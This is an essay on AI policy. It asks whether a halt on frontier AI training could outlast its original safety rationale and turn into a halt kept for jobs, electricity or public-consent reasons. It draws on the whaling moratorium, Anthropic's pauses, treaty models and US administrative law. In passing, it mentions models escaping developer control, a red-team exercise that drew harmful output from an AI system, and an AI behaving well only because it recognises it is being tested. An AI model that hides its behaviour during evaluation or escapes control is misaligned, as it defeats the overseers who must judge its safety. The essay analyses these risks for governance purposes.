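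Some evidence suggests that the delay was real. Anthropic had mentioned it on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably delayed. The blog also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

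The delay may also have had little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models how AI progress feeds on itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the group's estimate that the six-week delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is low partly because Anthropic continued its research during the delay. Such estimates are very uncertain, but the point about continuing research doesn't depend on the model.

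Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's measures. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept to this throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Safety and security work is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety work.

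These pauses resemble the one biologists called on recombinant DNA in 1974, because the people who stopped the work want to resume it and also judge when that is safe. The biologists at least held a meeting and published their terms for restarting. Amodei's plan for outside evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to, would provide a partial check on the companies' judgment. thezvi, who wants much stronger action, says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in without giving them the full employee-like access they promised.

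### From a pledge to pause to a speed limit

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if a model reached a capability threshold, meaning a defined level of ability, before the matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this pledge. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

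The Commission kept its whaling moratorium after the scientists had finished their work, whereas Anthropic weakened its promise to pause although nobody had shown that pausing would be unnecessary. The promise was a response to the danger of the models, but Anthropic weakened it because of competitors' behaviour, which better safeguards at Anthropic would not change. The company had written the policy itself and could change it without a vote.

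Anthropic's position has moved several times. In June it supported a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries would "agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune (2026)). Its November delay did not depend on competitors, but it was short and covered one stage of one model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He did not explain what evidence would convince him, and thezvi wants him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that covered every country.

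Amodei now calls for a federal law, and the principles he sets out for it in his second essay include a waiting period like Anthropic's own. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, no company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A fixed waiting period avoids some arguments about whether a condition has been met, because it ends after a set number of days. But Amodei would let a government agency lengthen it substantially at its discretion, and the passage that Lifland quotes includes no criteria for doing so.

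Amodei also supports a power to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He accepts that the government should be able to block models, but warns that disputes over these decisions seem unavoidable while the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. A cap is easier to measure, though somebody would still have to decide when to raise it.

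Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. He thinks many years of slowdown will be needed, and that developers should not build dangerous systems until they know "with high confidence" how to make them safe. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, responded to Amodei's second essay within hours. They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, UA.News reports.

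### Objections that safety research cannot meet

FLI's release lists the concerns behind the 2025 statement, starting with people losing their jobs and power, followed by civil liberties, human dignity and national security, and then extinction. Amodei's main concerns are loss of control and misuse, but he also mentions economic disruption. He argues that a slower pace would give the public time to deliberate about how society uses AI, a reason that goes beyond technical safety. Altman gave a similar reason in July, saying that society might need time "to harden around these new capability levels" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

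A halt on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, would have different reasons again. Some American towns and counties have suspended approvals for new ones, mostly because of the electricity, water and land they use and the noise they make. These suspensions can slow AI as a side effect, since companies need the computers to train larger models. Better alignment would not satisfy residents worried about their water supply, so if they and people who fear superintelligence support the same restriction, it can survive after either group's demand has been met. Lau and colleagues report that many candidates in the 2026 elections promised to act on data centres.

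Polls show that many people want limits on AI, but they reveal less about people's reasons. In the American poll that FLI published with its statement, 64 per cent thought that developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Taken literally, these people share the position that Sweden took on whaling in 1979 and would reconsider once there were scientific results. Only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the other 95 per cent includes anyone who wants modest regulation or has no opinion. FLI was also campaigning for the prohibition when it published the poll.

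More recent polls have the same limitation. A poll published in December 2026 by Transformer, the newsletter Hashim and colleagues write for, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll in November, AI and data centres had weighed heavily on the choice of more than half of voters. Because that figure combines AI with data centres, it doesn't show how many of those voters feared losing control of AI and how many were thinking of their electricity bills.

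## Whether a capability-triggered AI halt could shift to broader objections

Suppose a law or treaty halts the training of frontier models once one of them reaches a capability threshold, such as doing a month of AI research without human help. A whale stock may recover while nobody hunts it, but an ability that a company has built into a model does not go away during a halt. Even if the company deletes the model, its engineers know that their method worked. Reproducing the ability also takes less computing power over time. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), inspectors would have to monitor chip clusters a third as large each year to keep the same check on what people could build.

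Since the ability won't go away, such a halt can end only when somebody decides that the safeguards are good enough, and evidence about safeguards is never complete. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave people incentives to make an AI system produce harmful output. In about 3,000 hours of testing, nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A government that had relied on the first result would have been wrong, and after the second it could reasonably ask what people might find with more time.

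An AI system might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, so a demand for more evidence will often be reasonable. Outsiders will find it hard to tell a government that doubts the safeguards from one that would refuse to end the halt whatever the tests found.

### An invented halt

Suppose ten governments, including the United States and China, agree to stop all training runs above a certain size. The treaty's only stated reason is that a more capable model might escape its developers' control. A panel of eleven scientists will test the safeguards, and training can resume only if at least seven of the governments then vote for it. The first review is after three years.

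By nine votes to two, the panel reports that the safeguards work. Five governments vote to resume and five vote against.

| Government voting against | Its objection | What could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Two panel members dissented, and the tests covered only existing models | More testing |
| B | New models would put too many people out of work | A change in tax or welfare policy |
| C | Companies in two countries would own all the new models | A share in the models |
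| D | Data centres would take electricity that its towns need | New power stations |
| E | Its voters have never agreed to resume | A referendum |

The panel considers the treaty's condition met. A disputes this and is the only one of the five still arguing about escape. If B, C, D and E had accepted the panel's finding and voted on the treaty's reason alone, the vote would have been nine to one and the halt would have ended. C has objected to concentrated power since it signed. Only B, which has elected a new government since then, has clearly changed its reasons.

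Successful safety research makes some of these objections stronger. An employer can replace more workers with a model that reliably does what its owner wants, and a government that wants to watch its citizens can trust such a model more. Whaling was different, because better catch limits did not make harpooning crueller. A government that had been content to wait for the tests could come to oppose resuming AI development because the results were good.

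### Why a halt might last

Since 2023, some critics of an AI pause have argued that a temporary halt could easily become indefinite. They say governments could ban advanced AI openly, extend a pause meant to be short, or regulate so strictly that nobody could build anything. Extending a short pause is the possibility most like the whaling case. Many people who care little about AI escaping human control have other reasons to want a pause, such as fear for their jobs or a dislike of rapid change, and they would vote to extend it.

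German nuclear power is a well-known possible precedent for such a shift. In March 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, the German government shut its oldest reactors for three months. In May, a government safety commission found that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power failure. An ethics commission nevertheless recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade, and parliament agreed that summer. But much of the opposition predated Fukushima, so this is weaker evidence of rationale drift than it appears. An earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government had relaxed it only months before the accident.

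The critics also expect the original reason to last. If companies must prove that a system is safe, and the main fear is a system that hides its intentions, they may not be able to prove it for decades. Waiting could also make resumption more dangerous. If companies kept buying chips during a halt, they could train much larger models as soon as it ended, and governments that foresaw this might keep postponing the date. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) gives an illustrative model in which computing power doubles every six months, so three years of waiting would multiply it by 64. Extending a halt for this reason would not be a shift to broader objections, since the feared harm is the same. A halt that also limited chip production would avoid much of the problem.

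In a later version of the argument, a halt could continue indefinitely without any new reason for it. People who are neither very old nor very ill can wait until AI is safer, and those who decide when to resume might always come from that group. When the date for resuming arrives, they would prefer to wait a little longer, and so would their successors at the next date. People who make this argument accept that competition between countries would probably prevent endless delay, and worry more about a single body with wide discretion over the date.

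Researchers who study the possible welfare of AI have raised the same concern. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey on digital minds (computer systems that could have experiences of their own), lists among the uncertainties the risk that a moratorium on creating them might "be extended indefinitely." Its inclusion shows that some experts took the possibility seriously, but not how likely they thought it was.

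Supporters of a pause reply that it would have no fixed length from the start, and that governments would lift it once they agreed that AI was safe or agreed to accept the risk. That answers the charge of deception but not the worry about length, because the whaling governments could not reach such an agreement. A better reply is that experts could clear particular kinds of AI system one at a time while the others stayed off limits.

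The critics say that only something close to a world government could enforce a pause for decades. If they are right, a long pause without such a government would break down before it could become permanent, which also weakens their argument. Similarly, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an account of a plan by the AI Futures Project, a complete, permanent pause would probably fall apart within a few years or decades, and the risk of a secret project would grow the longer the pause lasted.

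According to Gan, the plan has the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 and restart in 2040. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, presents it as a proposal and not a prediction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute openly acknowledges in its own proposal that a five-year pause might not be long enough, so a government that joined could not later complain of a broken promise if the pause were extended because the original danger remained.

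### Why governments might resume

The governments that keep the whaling moratorium give up almost nothing, because few of their citizens ever hunted whales. Keeping an AI halt would mean giving up far more, including economic growth, medical research and weapons, and some of the world's richest companies would lobby governments to lift the halt. Amodei opposes a pause partly because of AI's benefits and partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). His company has a commercial interest in that view, but a defence minister with no financial stake in the company might well agree.

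An AI halt also depends on very few states. In the Whaling Commission, countries without whalers supply much of the blocking minority. The countries that matter most to an AI halt are the ones that would gain most from ending it, and the halt would fail if one of them left. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* casts doubt on whether a halt would begin, because Washington might not accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it, and Beijing might not pause while American firms were ahead.

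In Gan's model, such an agreement could break down because computing power keeps growing during the pause. Two countries pause, with the follower six months behind the leader. Both keep adding computing power, so a country that secretly resumed would advance faster the longer the pause had lasted. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. Each country would then have less time to detect cheating and respond, so it would have to pay for closer monitoring. The agreement stops being worthwhile for a country when monitoring costs more than that country gains from the agreement.

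In the main example this happens after 18.9 months. If both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify, it happens after 25.5 months, and if monitoring costs half as much, after 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. Gan stresses that the inputs are assumptions, so the exact figures mean little. But in each example where the countries do agree, a three-year halt would collapse before its first review, which would have been governments' first chance to keep it for new reasons.

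A country acting alone would have even less time. In the main example of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a pause has to last 35.5 months to make later development safe enough, but the country's lead allows only 12.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful about reaching an agreement. It argues that a moratorium serves a state's own interest when the harm from losing control of AI is large enough compared with the other stakes, and that public concern may be bringing governments closer to that point. The same reasoning suggests that a halt would end when safeguards improved, because each state would again have an interest in building AI, whatever its citizens thought about jobs.

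Evidence about AI also arrives faster than evidence about whales. Blue whales need decades to recover, but researchers can test a new safeguard on an existing model within weeks. Quick evidence could shorten a halt or prolong it, since one serious accident could outweigh years of good results. Finke notes that someone who wanted to keep a halt in place could even cause incidents on purpose. One database he cites lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors. Existing AI systems would probably remain in use during a halt, so a halt that lasted until incidents stopped could be very long.

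A halt agreed between rivals seems more likely to collapse early than to last on new grounds. A shift to new grounds becomes a serious possibility if every country able to build frontier AI has joined and inspectors can catch cheats. A government could then vote to continue the halt because of concerns about jobs or electricity use, without fearing that a rival would overtake it.

In the United States, other reasons for a halt already have supporters. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that American communities voted on about 45 measures concerning data centres in November 2026 and passed about 33 that restricted them, mainly because of utility bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Those figures are second-hand, from a tally cited by the technology site Tom's Hardware. If they are roughly right, many voters might welcome a halt on training because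 it would slow the building of data centres.

### Broader objections as good reasons

This drift is not necessarily a failure, because governments do not owe anybody permission to train a larger model. A parliament can decide that mass unemployment is a good enough reason to wait. Scientists who test safeguards have no special authority over how a country distributes wealth or power, and letting their finding settle the matter would also decide questions they were never asked. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence made public support a condition alongside scientific consensus for a similar reason.

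The line between safety and the other concerns is also hard to draw. Finke lists unemployment, military uses of AI and human extinction among the risks that might lead governments to sign an agreement. He recommends that the conditions for relaxing it cover "catastrophic societal developments" as well as misuse and AI systems that escape control. Under such a treaty, government B could cite job losses as its reason for voting against resuming and still be following the terms.

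B's conduct is harder to defend under the invented treaty, which mentions only escape. All ten governments accepted the halt because of the risk of escape, and some might not have signed a treaty about jobs, so B is using their signatures for a purpose they never agreed to. B could propose a new agreement on jobs and see who joined, but keeping the old one is easier because B needs only three other governments to vote with it.

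A halt on training is also a poor tool for some of these purposes. Companies could keep replacing workers with the models they already have. A town that needs electricity would do better to limit data centres directly. If more capable AI could have sped up medical research, people who are old or seriously ill would lose the most, and they may die before the next review.

The practical objection to drift is that it could weaken the incentive to do safety work. Finke expects companies with a financial stake in AI to work hard to meet whatever condition would relax the limits. A good condition would therefore lead them to fund safety research. If they meet it and the halt continues, they have less reason to fund that research and more reason to fight the next halt from the start.

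### How long a halt might last

A government deciding whether to join must guess how long the halt will last. Suppose it runs for three years, and that by the first review the safeguards have passed their test. At that review and each later one, governments renew the halt for another three years on new grounds with probability p. The expected length L is the first three years plus, with probability p, the same expected length again:

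L = 3 + p × L, which gives L = 3 ÷ (1 − p)

| Chance of renewal at each review | Expected length | Chance of lasting more than nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 years | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3.75 years | Under 1% |
| 0.5 | 6 years | 13% |
| 0.8 | 15 years | 51% |
| 0.9 | 30 years | 73% |

Most governments would not know p, and this uncertainty makes the expected halt longer. Suppose a government thinks p is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The expected length is 15 years if p is 0.2 and 3.75 years if p is 0.8, so the government should expect a halt of about 9.4 years. This is longer than the six years it would get from the average p of 0.5, because lowering p from 0.5 to 0.2 lengthens the halt more than raising it to 0.8 shortens it.

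In the model, p is the same at every review. In practice, p might rise if people get used to the halt, or fall if military pressure builds.

Some would refuse even a 3.75-year halt. A government that doubts it could detect cheating, or one that expects to overtake the leader soon, would not join for even one year. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's, and a leader that close to its rival would want everyone capable of catching up to join too. Some campaigners might also withhold support, because a halt likely to end on time implies that building superintelligence is acceptable in principle. Many opponents of whaling rejected the 2010 compromise for a similar reason. A government mainly afraid of losing control of AI could accept 3.75 years, since drift is expected to add only nine months.

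A 15-year halt would lose many people who had wanted one for safety reasons. Anyone who supported Plan A for its five-year pause would face one three times as long. Countries with little AI would be agreeing to stay behind for a generation of students and engineers. Armed forces would plan for the halt to fail, and might prepare secretly. Companies would spend money on defeating it in parliament or moving abroad. The governments most willing to join would be those that wanted a permanent ban anyway or had no prospect of building frontier AI.

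If the governments that want to resume AI development one day stay out, the remaining members are more likely to vote for renewal, which raises p and deters more of the countries the halt needs. People who fear AI therefore have a reason to make a halt easy to end once the safeguards work, even if they wouldn't mind it lasting.

### Drafting against drift

The most direct way to keep a halt from shifting to broader objections is to limit it by law to a fixed list of reasons. Anthropic has drafted such a bill, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The American government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. Only the Commerce Department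 could bring a case, and federal judges in Washington would decide it.

Such a list would keep out objections about jobs and electricity, but people who hold those objections could still argue from the listed reasons, as some whaling commissioners did when they quoted selectively from their scientists' report. European governments did much the same with their bans on genetically modified maize, until French judges struck two of them down. A closed list therefore needs somebody with the power to reject weak arguments. The courts would have that power under Anthropic's draft, whereas nobody had it over the whaling convention's requirement for scientific findings.

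A closed list may leave out a real danger that nobody foresaw or that builds up slowly. Truthout calls the bill lax and points out that AI companies could end up paying the salaries of the evaluators who judge their models. Drafters could let governments add a reason later by the same majority that adopted the halt, so any new reason would at least need a new vote.

A second approach is to give each objection its own law. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September 2026 that would pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place and would separately ban superintelligence. Someone who wants superintelligence never to exist could rely on the ban instead of trying to prolong the pause. Local limits on data centres similarly give people worried about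 their electricity bills a separate measure to rely on.

This helps only if the separate laws pass. If Government B failed to get a treaty on jobs, it would still be tempted to use the halt it already had. Opponents of whaling won a separate rule for the Antarctic in 1994 but kept defending the moratorium.

The pause in the House version of the Sanders and Casar bill also has a weak ending condition. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Legislators who wanted to keep the pause for any reason could prolong it by refusing to fund the department, much as opponents of whaling could withhold agreement on the inspection scheme. During the pause, companies could not modify or fine-tune the systems it covered, which would rule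 out many alignment experiments.

Expiry dates have a mixed record. The seal and crop bans outlasted theirs because large majorities still wanted the bans, but the dates forced governments to explain their decisions. Finke rates fixed time limits as easy to verify but poor at tracking the actual risk. Developers who expected a halt to expire would spend its last months preparing to speed up.

An expiry date limits drift better if the text also caps the number of renewals. New START, the 2010 treaty in which the United States and Russia limited their nuclear weapons, ran for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. The two governments used the extension, and the treaty has now expired. The cap ruled out another extension for any reason, including the danger of nuclear war, which had not gone away. An AI halt with a strict cap could likewise end while the safeguards were still failing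 their tests.

Finke's own proposal is meant to avoid both problems. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could add two years or let the agreement end. Any government could leave with four months' notice after extraordinary events. A deadlock over the conditions could therefore keep the agreement in force for no more than seven years, which addresses the fear of endless renewal. That risk would return once governments had agreed on conditions, because somebody would have to judge whether companies had met them.

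Independent experts could make that judgment, and their finding would lift the halt without a further vote. Governments might resist giving up that much power. Finke points out that they could weigh unemployment against escape differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious, and that some would refuse to join for that reason. A softer version would let the finding take effect unless three quarters of the governments voted against it. In the invented halt, the five opponents would be too few to block the finding, and training would resume.

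The whaling record shows how much this would depend on timing. At Kyoto in 1993, opponents of going ahead with the management scheme had exactly three quarters of the votes, so they could have blocked the scientists even under the reversed rule. At Ulsan in 2005 they had 56 per cent, which would not have been enough. The rule would also make choosing the experts a political fight. The biologists who ended their own pause in 1975 wanted to go back to work, and a panel chosen by AI companies would also have an interest in resuming.

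Governments could also lift a halt in stages. Finke imagines a limit on the computing power used in training, which governments would raise as confidence grew. Each step would let researchers study a slightly stronger model and gather evidence they could not get under a full halt. Small steps would also let governments deal with objections separately. For example, a government worried about electricity might accept a step small enough for its power supply. People who object to superintelligence on principle may be more willing to accept small steps than opponents of whaling were to accept small quotas, as long as the steps stop short of superintelligence.

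A fixed limit on computing power loosens even if no government changes it, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. If the threefold yearly change in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal is right, after three years a developer could do within the limit what would have taken 27 times as much computing power at the start. Governments would have to lower the limit every year to keep it equally strict, and each vote would be another chance to argue about issues other than the one that prompted the halt.

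The last remedy is to name public consent as a condition from the start. Government E could then raise its objection without being accused of changing the terms. But the drafters would have to specify how to measure consent. A referendum in each country would give a clear answer on a known date, while poll results can vary widely with the wording of the question. Adding a second condition also makes the halt harder to end. If the safeguards have a 60 per cent chance of passing by the first review, the public has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing, and the two are independent, the halt has a 30 per cent chance of ending then. Some governments would refuse to join on those terms, but all of them would know the terms before deciding.

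### What American agencies must do

American law already has a partial remedy for such a shift when a federal agency makes the decision. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers can't defend it later with new ones. Suppose the Commerce Department halted a model because it might escape, and a court then found that the evidence did not support this. The department could not defend the order by arguing that the model would also destroy jobs.

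The agency may start again, however. After losing in 1943, the Securities and Exchange Commission reached the same result with new reasoning, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947. In 2020 the Court applied the rule to the Trump administration's attempt to end protection from deportation for people who had entered the country illegally as children. The Department of Homeland Security could explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision with new reasons, but it could not defend the original decision with new reasons. An agency that wanted to continue an AI halt because of jobs would therefore have to announce that reason and repeat the required procedure. It would also need a statute that let it consider jobs, so the rule works best together with a closed list.

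The rule applies most clearly when an agency acts, but drift usually happens when nobody changes an old restriction. Companies could prompt a decision by formally asking the agency to repeal the halt. If it refused, it would have to give reasons, which the companies could challenge in court. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's reasons for declining to regulate greenhouse gases had to come from the statute. Judges generally defer to an agency that refuses to change a rule, so a company would often lose, but the agency's reasons would be on record.

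Neither Congress nor a group of governments voting under a treaty has to meet this standard. If Congress imposed a halt by statute with no end date, a minority of senators could block its repeal without giving a reason.
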